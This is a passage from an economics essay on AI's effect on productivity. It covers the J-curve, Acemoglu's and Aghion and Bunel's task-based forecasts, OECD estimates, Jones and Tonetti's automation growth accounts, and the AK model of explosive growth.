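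Bontadini and colleagues expect AI's J-curve to be shallow because AI reaches firms as a software update on computers they already own, whereas steam needed new railways and ports. Surveys also show rapid adoption. But the insurer in the opening example could have had its model running in a day and still needed six months of staff time to use it well.

### Testing an argument that fits every number

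Economists have used the J-curve to explain both ordinary and strong productivity growth in the US. Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan (2026), in *Monetary Policy during Technological Transformation*, describe ordinary TFP growth alongside soaring AI investment as consistent with the early part of the curve. According to The Decoder, Brynjolfsson, who has co-founded an AI consulting firm, reads strong productivity growth in 2025 as a sign that the economy is leaving the investment phase for a "harvest phase". A fall in TFP could also be read as the bottom of the curve. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, calculates negative TFP growth for 2026 in an interview with 冯 (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, but he takes it as evidence that no AI miracle has occurred.

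Because the J-curve can explain slow, ordinary or fast growth, it needs support from evidence other than TFP, and some comes from individual firms. In the same article, Jason Furman sorts companies into those that have hired people to explore AI but have not yet seen results, a majority that hardly use it, and perhaps 10 percent that have found large gains. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites Census Bureau data on early adopters of industrial AI, most of which went through disruption and then improved. The J-curve implies these patterns, though such data can easily miss firms that gave up on AI or went out of business.

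The rival explanations hold that the weakness is real. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, expects AI to disappoint because it creates a bottleneck that earlier digital tools mostly avoided. In Goraya's model, from *The Rise of Intangible Capital and the Macroeconomic Implications*, the shift towards software and other intangibles makes it costlier for firms to adjust their investment, which can lower aggregate productivity. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson count these adjustment costs as a form of hidden capital. The disagreement is over whether the spending pays off later, which will only become clear in later years.

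Surveys can test whether the hidden spending exists. Suppose unrecorded AI investment has held measured growth down by half a point a year for five years. That investment must have risen by about 2.5 percent of GDP over that period. If the increase consists of staff time and wages are 60 percent of GDP, employees must be spending an additional 4 percent or so of their paid hours, or an hour and forty minutes of a forty-hour week, on redesigning work and learning new methods. A British survey has already asked roughly 400 firms how much time their employees spend on building and organising data. Bontadini and colleagues used the answers to estimate data investment at around 10 percent of the market economy, far above what the national accounts record.

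Current evidence suggests that most firms are nowhere near such a figure. The Richmond Fed's *AI Survey Appendix*, which covers 700 firms, reports that 85 percent invest in AI and that they spend $8.3 million on average, but the median firm spends $35,000. Even with nine unrecorded dollars for every recorded one, the typical firm would have little unrecorded investment. Carollo and colleagues also find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. If a J-curve is under way, a small number of large companies must account for most of it. Finance chiefs in the survey reported productivity gains averaging 3.0 percent, while their revenue figures imply 1.8 percent. The difference could reflect a delay before the gains show up in revenue, as the J-curve predicts, or optimism among the finance chiefs.

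Firm valuations are another way to test the J-curve. If it is right, companies that have reorganised around AI should be worth more than similar companies with the same recorded assets, and should later produce more. A premium that disappears while TFP is still weak would count against the J-curve. Valuations below recorded cost would also count against it, provided that researchers agree beforehand not to discard them.

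The strictest test is whether TFP recovers. In the invented example, TFP starts rising in the first year that hidden investment stops growing, and recorded GDP is back above its starting point four years after the low. Anyone who invokes the J-curve should therefore name the asset, the ratio of hidden to recorded spending and the year by which the return should show. One good year would not be enough evidence, because measured productivity also moves with the business cycle. Syverson (2026), in *Understanding AI and Productivity*, judges that the rise and fall of US productivity during the pandemic was probably mostly spurious.

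The return might also be smaller than firms expect. Bounfour and colleagues assume that organisational capital loses 40 percent of its value a year. At that rate, recorded GDP in the example would settle at 101 instead of 102, because firms would have to keep rebuilding what they had built. New generations of AI could make procedures obsolete even faster.

### How much a J-curve can hide from a forecaster

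The J-curve matters a lot for forecasts of ordinary size, because an error of half a point a year is larger than many economists' whole estimate of AI's effect. Weak TFP today therefore cannot rule out a real acceleration of that size. The same error can later make growth look better than it is. A forecaster who saw TFP growth of 1.9 percent in year 5 of the example and projected it forward would be nearly a point too high, because the surge is a delayed return on old spending and fades on its own.

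A takeoff would be too large for unrecorded investment to hide. Suppose true output grew by 19 percent a year, as in a slow takeoff, while recorded GDP kept growing by 2 percent. Unrecorded investment would have to be 14 percent of true output in the first year, 27 percent in the second and 46 percent in the fourth. By then, nearly half of the economy's workers and machines would be making assets missing from the statistics, and households would be no better off than in an ordinary decade.

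## Acemoglu's ten-year forecast: AI as a gain in total factor productivity

Daron Acemoglu estimates how much of the economy's work AI will make cheaper over ten years, adds up the savings and counts them as TFP. He doesn't start from spending on data centres, models or subscriptions. He forecasts a total gain of about 0.7 percent, the lowest of the well-known forecasts. Some economists who use almost the same formula get results ten or more times as high, so the disagreement is mostly about the formula's four inputs.

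### Hulten's theorem

The formula comes from a theorem that Charles Hulten published in 1978. Suppose hauliers sell services worth 5 in an economy with a GDP of 100, and better route planning lets them do the same work with 10 percent fewer drivers, trucks and litres of fuel. This frees resources worth 0.5. In a competitive economy, those resources can earn as much elsewhere, so they produce about 0.5 of other goods. GDP rises by 0.5 percent without any extra labour or capital, and growth accounting records the whole gain as TFP.

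rise in TFP = sum over all activities of (sales ÷ GDP) × productivity gain

The weights are based on sales rather than value added because more productive hauliers save on the fuel they buy as well as on their own drivers. Total sales exceed GDP because they include what firms sell to one another. If total sales are 1.8 times GDP and every industry becomes 1 percent more productive, GDP rises by 1.8 percent.

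The theorem is convenient because a forecaster doesn't need to know who buys from whom, or how customers respond to lower prices. But it requires an efficient economy, in which prices reflect costs, and it is exact only for tiny gains.

### From 20 percent of tasks to 0.66 percent of TFP

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applies the theorem to tasks instead of industries. Economists call a task exposed if AI could substantially cut the time it takes. In his calculation, exposed tasks account for 20 percent of GDP, and firms will find it profitable to use AI in 23 percent of those within ten years, so the affected tasks account for 4.6 percent of GDP. AI saves 27 percent of the labour cost of these tasks. Labour makes up 53.5 percent of their total cost, so AI cuts that total by 0.27 × 0.535, or 14.4 percent.

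TFP gain over ten years = 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.66 percent

That is 0.07 percentage points a year. The first version of the paper used a labour share of 57 percent and got 0.71 percent, the figure Cunningham quotes.

Higher TFP leads firms to invest more, so GDP eventually rises by more than the 0.66 percent gain in TFP. In the standard growth model, dividing that gain by a labour share of 0.6 gives a rise in GDP of about 1.1 percent. In a $30 trillion economy, that is about $330 billion a year, less than half of what the five big technology firms planned to spend on capital in 2026. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the firms invest worldwide and also serve customers abroad. Still, if Acemoglu is right, much of that investment will be hard to justify.

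### Why Aghion and Bunel get ten times as much

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, use Acemoglu's formula with inputs based on their own reading of the evidence and get 6.8 percent over ten years. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, a web tool updated in November 2026, compares the two sets of inputs and lets readers try their own. The last column below gives the result of changing one of Acemoglu's four inputs at a time.

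| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | Acemoglu's result with this input changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed tasks, share of GDP | 20% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.0% |
| Share of these worth automating | 23% | 50% | 2.2 | 1.4% |
| Labour cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 | 1.0% |
| Labour share of cost | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 | 0.7% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | 10 | |

On a logarithmic scale, exposure accounts for nearly half of the gap, the share worth automating for a third, and the cost saving for about a sixth. The tool also covers the work of Anton Korinek, Charles Jones and colleagues, who applied the formula in 2026 to scenarios that range from 0.12 to 2.10 points a year.

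The 20 percent exposure figure comes from a study that rated individual tasks by how much time a language model could save. The 60 percent figure comes from a study of how far AI overlaps with the abilities a job requires. Aghion and Bunel acknowledge that the 60 percent figure refers to tasks, not GDP, and assume the two are similar. A bigger worry is that a broad measure probably includes a lot of work that AI speeds up only a little. Multiplying it by a 40 percent saving, which comes from experiments on work well suited to AI, probably overstates the gain.

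Aghion and Bunel have the better argument on which tasks are worth automating. Acemoglu's 23 percent comes from a study of which computer vision tasks were worth automating at the costs of the time, so using it for a ten-year forecast assumes that AI won't get cheaper. The same study projects that the share would rise in ten years to about 50 percent if costs fell by 22 percent a year, and to about 80 percent if they halved every year. Posted prices for leading language models have since fallen by roughly a quarter a year, so 50 percent looks reasonable if we count only computing costs. But firms also have to pay staff to fit the AI into their work, and those wages don't fall when computing gets cheaper.

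The savings differ because the papers use different experimental results. Acemoglu averages a 14 percent gain among customer service workers and a 40 percent gain among people doing professional writing. Aghion and Bunel use 25 percent for customer service, because the gain grew as workers got used to the tool, and add an experiment in which programmers gained 56 percent. Acemoglu leaves out the programming experiment because it tested a single, narrowly defined task.

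Using the lowest and highest input values they find in the literature, Aghion and Bunel get a range of 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year. Acemoglu's result is at the bottom of that range, and a result that low requires the most pessimistic reading of nearly every input.

### The OECD's version

In *Miracle or Myth?*, OECD economists Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024) also multiply exposure, adoption and savings, but sector by sector. They then add two effects that a simple product misses. Cheaper legal and financial services lower costs for the firms that buy them, which raises the total gain. But sectors that AI barely improves may grow as a share of the economy, which would reduce it. Economists call this drag the Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who described it in the 1960s. For example, if banking becomes very efficient and people don't want much more banking, spending and workers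 move to activities such as construction and care, where productivity grows slowly.

*Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026) finds that the second effect stays small if customers readily switch between sectors or if workers and capital can move freely, and matters more otherwise.

In *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) at the OECD get higher numbers than Acemoglu partly because of an accounting choice. They use a gain of 30 percent, close to Acemoglu's 27, but apply it to the whole cost of a task and not just to labour. They reason that someone who finishes a report sooner also ties up the computer and the office for less time. Dropping the labour share from Acemoglu's formula would raise his result from 0.66 to 1.24 percent. Their argument holds only if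 firms use the freed equipment and space for something else.

For the United States, their 2025 paper projects that AI will add 0.4 to 1.3 points a year to labour productivity growth. That range includes the effect of induced investment, so it isn't directly comparable with Acemoglu's 0.07 points of TFP. *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Productivity* (2025), a review of the OECD's work and related studies, estimates the gain in TFP alone at about 0.3 to 0.7 points. The projected gains in labour productivity are smaller for Japan and Italy, at 0.2 to 0.8 points, because they have fewer firms in finance, software and professional services, and their firms adopt AI more slowly.

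### Checking the inputs against newer evidence

Acemoglu's adoption figure now looks low. Filippucci and colleagues project adoption from the spread of earlier technologies, counting only firms that use AI in their core business. About 30 percent of US firms will do so by 2034 if AI spreads as slowly as electricity did, and about 60 percent will if it spreads as fast as mobile phones did. Acemoglu's 23 percent is below even the slow path, while Aghion and Bunel's 50 percent is within the range. The comparison is loose, because a firm can adopt AI in its core business and still use it in only some of the tasks where it would help. The OECD estimates are probably too high because they treat adopters as using AI in all of those tasks.

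Evidence on savings also suggests a higher forecast. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) reports experiments in which people did consulting, data analysis and management tasks with language models of different ages. Each year of progress in the leading models was associated with an 8 percent fall in task time. If Acemoglu's 27 percent saving describes the models of 2023, five more years at that rate would raise it to 52 percent, and his forecast would rise to about 1.3 percent.

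Bigger savings on the same tasks could raise Acemoglu's estimate to at most 2.5 percent (0.046 × 0.535), the gain if AI did all the affected work for free. Forecasts in the range of Aghion and Bunel's need AI to reach many more tasks. The OECD's exposure figures, like Acemoglu's, rely on older evidence, task ratings that describe the language models of 2023, with or without extra software built on top. Anyone who thinks AI can now do much more than those models could should raise the exposure figure first.

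Firms' own reports are a rough check on the total. The Richmond Fed's survey of finance chiefs found an average gain of 3.0 percent as reported and 1.8 percent when calculated from revenue, both already above Acemoglu's long-run 1.1 percent. A few heavy users can pull up an average, so the survey doesn't refute him, but it makes his figure look more like a lower bound than a central estimate.

### When a first-order approximation breaks down

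Hulten's theorem is a first-order approximation, so it uses the economy's current weights and ignores how the gain changes them. When a task becomes cheaper but is a poor substitute for other work, customers buy only a little more of it, and its share of spending shrinks. If it is a good substitute, customers switch to it and its share grows.

A standard formula captures both cases. Let s be the share of costs in the affected tasks, A the factor by which their productivity rises, and σ the elasticity of substitution between them and everything else:

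output after ÷ output before = [1 − s + s × A^(σ−1)]^(1/(σ−1))

When σ is 1, this becomes A^s, the shares stay constant, and Hulten's theorem holds for gains of any size, provided they are measured in logarithms. The table applies the formula to three sets of inputs: Acemoglu's, those from *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, and an invented case in which AI makes 30 percent of the economy's work ten times cheaper.

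| Elasticity (σ) | 2.5% of costs, 27% cheaper | 11.3% of costs, 64% cheaper | 30% of costs, 90% cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 7.8% | 37% |
| 0.5 | 0.7% | 9.7% | 58% |
| 1 | 0.8% | 12.2% | 100% |
| 2 | 0.9% | 19.9% | 270% |

(Total rise in output, before any induced investment.)

The elasticity makes almost no difference for gains of the size Acemoglu expects, so critics of his forecast are wrong to focus on its being first-order. If the gains are large, the elasticity can matter more than any of the four inputs.

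A forecast also depends on whether the saving is measured as extra output per hour or as less time per task. A worker who gets 27 percent more done per hour needs 21 percent less time for the same work, and some of the experiments report one measure while some report the other. Confusing them barely changes a small forecast, but the difference matters when the gains are large. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* projects an average productivity gain of 175 percent for the decade, and multiplies it by 19.9 percent of tasks and a labour share of 57 percent to get about 20 percent. The 175 percent can't be a cost saving, because no firm can save more than the whole cost. Putting the productivity gain straight into the formula amounts to assuming an elasticity of 2, as the bottom row of the table shows. If tasks complement each other, the same experiments support a forecast less than half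 as large. The calculation also assumes that firms will use AI in every exposed task.

Complements seem to have been common historically. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, extend Hulten's theorem to large changes and find that the growing weight of slow-improving industries took 20 percentage points off US TFP growth between 1948 and 2014, or roughly 0.3 points a year. Complements also make shortages more damaging. Oil had few substitutes in the 1970s, so its share of spending rose when it became scarce, and allowing for this nearly triples their estimate of the damage to world output. An economy full of complements therefore loses more when an essential input disappears than it gains when that input becomes much more abundant, and a first-order forecast will be too high for a technology that greatly improves only some kinds of work.

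### What the formula leaves out, and Acemoglu's reasons

The calculation covers only existing tasks that become cheaper, and it fixes the set of affected tasks in advance. It leaves out new products, new kinds of work and faster research. All of these limits could make the forecast too low. However, Acemoglu points out that some of the new work AI makes possible, such as manipulating people online, has negative social value even if it adds to GDP.

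He leaves out AI's effect on science because he thinks large changes of that kind are unlikely within ten years. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that a paper about AI's effect on the whole economy can't dismiss the most important channel in a sentence, and argues that even a modest shift towards computing in research could double productivity growth. The criticism of the paper's scope is fair. Acemoglu estimates only what AI will add by saving time on today's work, but readers often quote his result as an estimate of AI's whole effect on the economy. His judgement about science also dates from 2024, and AI does considerably more research now.

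Acemoglu's other reason for caution is that early experiments tested tasks that are easy to learn and have a clear measure of success. Much of the remaining work depends on context and gives AI no obvious right answer to learn from, so he expects smaller savings there. According to Cunningham, this adjustment lowered the first version's estimate from 0.71 to 0.53 percent. The adjustment was reasonable for the models of 2023, but the case for it weakens as newer models do well on less clearly defined work. The experiments on consulting and management tasks are some evidence that they do.

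### A higher level of output, not faster growth

Making tasks cheaper raises output once, and after every firm that benefits from AI has adopted it, output grows at its old rate again. Aghion and Bunel illustrate this with two earlier booms. Labour productivity growth in Europe rose from 1.8 to 3.1 percent a year as factories electrified, then fell to 1.4 percent. In the United States, it rose from 1.4 to 2.2 percent with the spread of computers and the internet, then fell to 1.0 percent. They calculate that AI will add between 0.8 and 1.3 points a year to productivity growth for a decade if it matches either boom. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's version of the task formula also produces a temporary boost to growth. AI adds 1.5 percent to GDP by 2035 but only 3.7 percent by 2075, and its yearly contribution to growth peaks at 0.2 points in 2032.

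With larger inputs, AI would still raise growth only until the one-time gain was complete. If AI affected every task in the economy, firms found all of them worth automating, and Acemoglu's cost saving applied throughout, TFP would rise by 14.4 percent. Spread over ten years, that is about 1.4 points a year, faster than during the computer boom.

The task method can produce lasting fast growth only if the savings keep compounding or AI keeps reaching new tasks. If task time kept falling by 8 percent a year, for 20 percent of tasks with a labour share of 57 percent, this would at first add 0.95 points a year to TFP growth. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5, the affected tasks would shrink as a share of spending, and the contribution would fall to 0.44 points after twenty years. With an elasticity of 2, the affected tasks would make up 40 percent of spending after twenty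 years, and the contribution would be 3.4 points a year and still rising. Even if the time needed for every kind of human work fell by 8 percent a year, output per worker would grow by only 8.7 percent a year once investment caught up, less than half the rate of a slow takeoff.

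## Past automation counted again: Jones and Tonetti's accounts of US growth

Machines have been taking over tasks for well over a century, so past growth is evidence of what automation can add. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti rework the US growth accounts task by task. They conclude that most recorded TFP growth came from machines getting better at an expanding set of tasks, and that AI will probably accelerate growth gradually. Both are Stanford economists, and Jones has worked for Anthropic since June 2026 while on leave.

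### What a firm gains when a machine takes over

In their framework, output comes from a fixed list of tasks, such as tilling soil or planting seed. Workers or machines can do each task, and firms choose whichever is cheaper. The tasks are complements, so plenty of one does little to make up for a shortage of another. The March 2026 draft sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3.

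Suppose a task costs $100 when a worker does it and $130 when a machine does it, and the machine's cost falls by 3.6 percent a year while the worker's stays the same. After about seven years the costs are equal and the firm switches, but it saves nothing at first. Ten years after the switch, the machine does the task for $69, saving the firm $31. Jones and Tonetti prove that when automation is gradual, the switches themselves contribute exactly zero to TFP growth. The gain comes afterwards, because machines improve faster than people.

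Acemoglu's method counts the productivity gain when a firm switches a task from a worker to AI, because he assumes that AI is already cheaper by then. This is compatible with Jones and Tonetti's result, which is for gradual automation. If a new model suddenly becomes good enough to do a task for a tenth of the wage, firms get a one-time jump in productivity that the gradual case leaves out.

Their equation for TFP growth is:

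TFP growth = other TFP growth + workers' improvement + capital share × (machines' improvement − workers' improvement)

Workers' improvement means that workers get better at a given task without better machines. Other TFP growth covers everything else, such as better products or a better allocation of resources between firms. The capital share measures how much of the work machines do, weighted by cost.

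### Why workers' own improvement comes out near zero

In the US private business sector, TFP grew by 1.2 percent a year between 1950 and 2023, and capital's share of income averaged 0.35. To work out the remaining figures, Jones and Tonetti start from the 2.3 percent annual growth in output per hour, adjusted for changes in labour's share of income.

Some of that growth arose because machines took over tasks, which let the same number of people do more of each remaining one. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines took over 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. With an elasticity of 0.3, this made labour 1.7 ÷ (1 − 0.3) = 2.4 percent more effective each year. Subtracting 2.4 from 2.3 leaves −0.1 percent a year for workers' own improvement and other TFP growth together. Machines must then have improved about 3.6 points a year faster than workers, because −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6 is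 roughly 1.2.

The −0.1 is an upper bound on what workers' improvement and other TFP growth added, and the 3.6 is a lower bound on machines' lead. Both bounds assume that the tasks machines take over use at least as much labour as the average remaining task. Jones and Tonetti defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that work people find hard, such as long calculations, is often easy for machines, while walking and seeing are easy for people and hard for machines.

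Workers have barely improved beyond the effect of more schooling, which the official figures have already removed. Jones and Tonetti think today's graduate would probably not be much better at writing an essay without a computer than a graduate of 1950.

They also ask how much TFP growth the economy would have lost if machines had kept improving but had never taken over another task.

| Sector | TFP growth | Workers' improvement plus other TFP (at most) | Machines' lead over workers (at least) | TFP growth lost without further automation (at least) |
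|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business, from 1950 | 1.2 | −0.1 | 3.6 | 87% |
| Agriculture, from 1950 | 3.3 | 1.5 | 3.2 | 28% |
| Computers, from 1987 | 12.8 | 9.0 | 9.5 | 20% |
| Motor vehicles, from 1987 | 1.7 | −0.5 | 5.5 | 57% |
| Retail trade, from 1987 | 1.7 | 0.2 | 8.5 | 50% |
| Software, from 1987 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 3.8 | 50% |

(The first three columns of figures are in percent or percentage points a year.)

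The 87 percent loss arises because tasks are complements. If machines had been confined to the tasks they did in 1950, they would have become so cheap that their share of income fell from 35 percent to almost nothing, and further improvements would hardly have mattered. The calculation assumes that machines would have improved just as fast with no new uses, which Jones and Tonetti acknowledge is unrealistic.

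The share of past growth due to automation therefore depends on the definition. It is zero if automation means only the moment when machines take over a task, and at least 87 percent of TFP growth if it includes everything that machines later added in tasks they took over after 1950. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Balsinde, 2026), a summary of a talk by Jones and Tonetti, puts the share at "around half" of economic growth.

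Much of TFP growth, usually read as technical progress in general, may therefore be progress in machines. It ends up in the residual because the price indexes used don't count it as extra capital. A better index that raised measured capital growth by 1 point a year would lower TFP growth by 0.35 points and cut the machines' lead from 3.6 points to about 2.6.

### Asking a language model what machines could do in 1957

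Official statistics don't record which tasks machines do. Jones and Tonetti considered hiring research assistants to search the literature, but instead used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, which looks up sources and writes reports. They asked it to list, for each sector, at least 100 essential tasks that already existed in 1950 and that people could in principle do. They then asked what percentage of each task machines did in years such as 1957 and 1967, and averaged the answers with equal weights. For private business, the automated share rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023.

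The ChatGPT estimates of past automation are the weakest part of the work. Nobody has a reliable record of how automated each task was in 1957, but a language model can still produce a precise percentage. The instructions for the car industry even refer to the "fraction of farms" that had automated a task, apparently left over from the version for agriculture. A disclaimer in Jones and Tonetti's earlier draft, from January 2026, called the ChatGPT estimate the key "weak link" in their results. They plan to repeat the queries many times to get standard errors, but consistent answers from the model would not show that its estimates are accurate.

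The March draft also tests the case where the true automation rate is half of ChatGPT's estimate. Workers' improvement and other TFP growth could then total 1.1 percent a year, nearly all of TFP growth, and the machines' lead could be as small as 0.1 points. The table gives no figure for the growth lost without automation in this case. Halving the rate means machines did about 64 percent of tasks in 2023 instead of 81 percent. Reasonable people could disagree by that much about how automated the economy is, so the historical finding is plausible but not yet established.

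Counting only tasks that existed in 1950 may also push the estimate up, because it excludes work that people have taken on since, such as repairing computers. Jones and Tonetti reply that most inventions are new ways of doing old tasks. For example, farmers once tilled with oxen and now use satellite-guided tractors. They also tried a version with new goods that need new tasks, and report that it gave many of the same predictions.

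### Two tasks, one of them almost free

Weak links are easiest to see in an economy with only two tasks. Suppose 100 workers produce only houses. Fifty design them, fifty build them, and each group earns half of all income. The elasticity of substitution between design and building is 0.2. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post critical of Jones and Tonetti, reports that value from a mid-2026 draft. Then software makes the designers more productive.

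| Designers' productivity | Output if nobody changes jobs | Output if designers can become builders | Workers still designing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| 2 times | 117 | 135 | 36 |
| 10 times | 119 | 198 | 14 |
| 1,000 times | 119 | 237 | 0.4 |
| Design is free | 119 | 238 | 0 |

If nobody changes jobs, doubling designers' productivity gives almost the whole gain, because the fifty builders then have all the plans they can use. If designers retrain and build as well as the others, output more than doubles, but it stops rising once everyone is building. After that, output can grow only if building itself improves or machines start doing it.

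Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a summary of a journal article by Jones, reports his estimate that AI could replace half of the economy's inputs and raise GDP by only 19 percent (the 119 in the table). Jones's formula holds the output of all other tasks fixed, so it leaves out what displaced workers could produce elsewhere. If they moved to other tasks and were as productive as the people already there, the same elasticity would give a gain of 138 percent. Over several decades many of them would move, so 19 percent is a poor guide to the long run. The full simulations do let workers and capital move between tasks.

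The asymmetry that made the oil shortages of the 1970s so costly also applies to breakdowns. Neely (2026), in *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not*, reports another of Jones and Tonetti's results. If tasks worth 1 percent of GDP become ten times more productive, output rises by less than 1 percent, but if they become ten times less productive, output immediately falls by 68 percent. The 68 percent loss also matches an elasticity of 0.2 with nobody changing jobs. Once workers and machines had moved to the failing tasks, the loss would be about 6 percent.

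### Projections, and how the elasticity changes them

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Spending on research produces ideas, ideas improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks in both production and research. This raises output, which funds more research. The loop speeds up growth, but the tasks still done by humans limit the acceleration.

In the March draft, if machines keep their historical lead of 3.6 points, growth in income per person rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075. Income in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would have been at a constant growth rate, compared with 19 percent higher in the January draft. For about 75 years, it makes almost no difference whether machines eventually do every task or people always keep a few.

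In the fast scenario, machines everywhere improve as quickly as they did in the computer industry, with a lead of 9.5 points. Growth starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Jones's slides from a May talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), show higher growth, at 7.3 percent in 2030 and 13 percent in 2040. The simulation starts in 2020, but the speed-up did not happen then, so the 2060 date is better read as forty years after machines everywhere begin to improve like computers.

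Newer numbers may differ again, since Jones and Tonetti published another version in November 2026.

Both scenarios depend on the elasticity. The next table applies Jones and Tonetti's formula for tasks that become completely free and adds a column in which displaced workers and equipment move to the remaining tasks.

| Elasticity between tasks | Software free (2% of GDP) | Half of all labour's tasks free (a third of GDP) | The same, if displaced workers and equipment move |
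|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% | 72% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% | 125% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% | 406% |
| 1 | unlimited | unlimited | unlimited |

(Total rise in GDP.)

The elasticity also decides how the slow scenario ends. Jones and Tonetti summarise the feedback loop in a number that is approximately:

feedback = (workers' improvement + automation rate ÷ (1 − elasticity)) ÷ growth of total output

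Growth eventually settles at a steady rate if feedback is below 1 and explodes if it is above 1. In the slow scenario, where the elasticity is 0.3, feedback is 0.95, just below that threshold. This implies growth of 19 percent a year in the very long run, the same pace as Christiano's slow takeoff, but the economy approaches that rate so slowly that growth barely rises this century. If the elasticity were 0.5 and the other inputs stayed the same, feedback would be about 1.3, and even a continuation of past trends would end in an explosion.

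### Will the weak links hold?

Jones and Tonetti defend the low elasticity between tasks with estimates of how easily capital replaces labour. One review puts the average at 0.3, and newer estimates range from 0.4 to 0.7. These estimates include the effect of machines taking over tasks, so the elasticity between the tasks themselves should be lower. Jones and Tonetti also point out that computers' share of income fell from 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent even though computing power grew enormously, as happens when an input is a poor substitute for the others. However, Bontadini and colleagues found that the share of digital capital as a whole rose sharply after 2017.

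Evidence for a much higher elasticity comes from the pandemic, when a lot of office work suddenly moved online. *Comment on Barnett 2025* argues that the tasks that moved were not a random sample, and that an elasticity estimated from small changes can fall quickly when remote labour grows a thousandfold. The second objection also applies to Jones and Tonetti, who use one constant elasticity for changes far larger than any in their data.

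Firms can also work around a weak link. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) notes that ideas in the model improve machines across all tasks at once, whereas firms have strong reasons to aim research at whatever is holding them back. He would also like a model in which people and AI do a task together, so that better AI makes the remaining workers more productive. A partial reply is that firms have always aimed research at expensive bottlenecks, and the historical automation rate already includes the results. But they may have more success with AI than they did in the past.

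Bayesian Investor raises the most important objection, that AI and robots may take over the weak links. The blogger expects robots to do general physical work about as well as people by around 2030, and growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, so they could hardly reflect such a change. The two economists don't rule it out, and in their model growth explodes if machines eventually do everything. But Jones argues that the vast majority of weak links must be automated before growth speeds up, and that this takes time. He gives the example of self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than twenty years after the US defence research agency's 2005 race for driverless vehicles.

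Some economists who are optimistic about AI's abilities still agree with him on timing. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, expect an explosion in capabilities, but call growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4 to 5 percent as a baseline. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and co-authors in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

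If AI took over nine tenths of the remaining human tasks within ten years, the automation rate would be about 23 percent a year, compared with 1.7 percent for private business since 1950 and 4.2 percent in the computer industry. Under Jones and Tonetti's equations, with an elasticity of 0.3 and a steady labour share, output per worker would then grow by roughly 33 percent a year. Bayesian Investor's forecast is therefore compatible with their theory of weak links, but it requires an automation rate more than ten times the historical one for private business.

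## When capital can replace labour everywhere: explosive growth without a rise in TFP

In Jones and Tonetti's slow scenario, tasks that only people can do hold growth back for most of a century. If machines could do those tasks too, including building more machines, output would no longer depend on the number of workers. Growth could then be many times today's rate without further technical progress, and a growth accountant would credit nearly all of it to capital.

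### Output in proportion to machines

Suppose one machine makes A units of output a year, and the output can be bread, haircuts or more machines. With K machines, total output Y is:

Y = A × K

People save a share s of output and spend it on new machines, while a fraction δ of the existing machines wears out every year. The stock therefore gains s × A × K machines and loses δ × K. Dividing the difference by K gives the growth rate of the stock, and output grows at the same rate because it is proportional to the stock:

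growth of output = s × A − δ

Economists call this the AK model. The machines need no workers, so each new one adds as much output as the first. This avoids the falling returns that slow growth in the standard model, and growth continues as long as people keep saving, even if A never changes.

Suppose each machine produces its own value in a year, so that A is 1. If people save 40 percent of output and machines lose 10 percent of their value a year, growth is 0.4 − 0.1, or 30 percent, which is Davidson's threshold for explosive growth. If machines lost a quarter of their value each year, as servers do, growth would be 15 percent. If machines lost 10 percent but people also saved only 10 percent, there would be no growth.

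The result depends heavily on A. Rich countries own capital worth roughly three years of output, so an automated economy that got no more from each dollar of capital would have an A of about one third. If it saved 20 percent of its output and lost 5 percent of its capital to depreciation each year, it would grow by 1.7 percent a year. Replacing every worker is therefore not enough for explosive growth, because the machines must also produce more machines quickly.

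*The AI Industrial Explosion*, a post that estimates this speed, finds that they could. It starts from US input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, and estimates how fast a fully automated economy could copy its own capital if it concentrated on the industries needed for that. With no other technical progress, such an economy could double in about a year. This estimate probably differs from the one-third figure because much of today's capital is housing and roads, which machines that build machines mostly don't need.

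That rate is a maximum, because reaching it leaves almost nothing for people to consume. With 10 percent depreciation and all output reinvested, doubling in a year implies an A of about 1.1. An economy with the same A and depreciation that saved 20 percent of its output would grow by 12 percent a year.

### One boom in two sets of accounts

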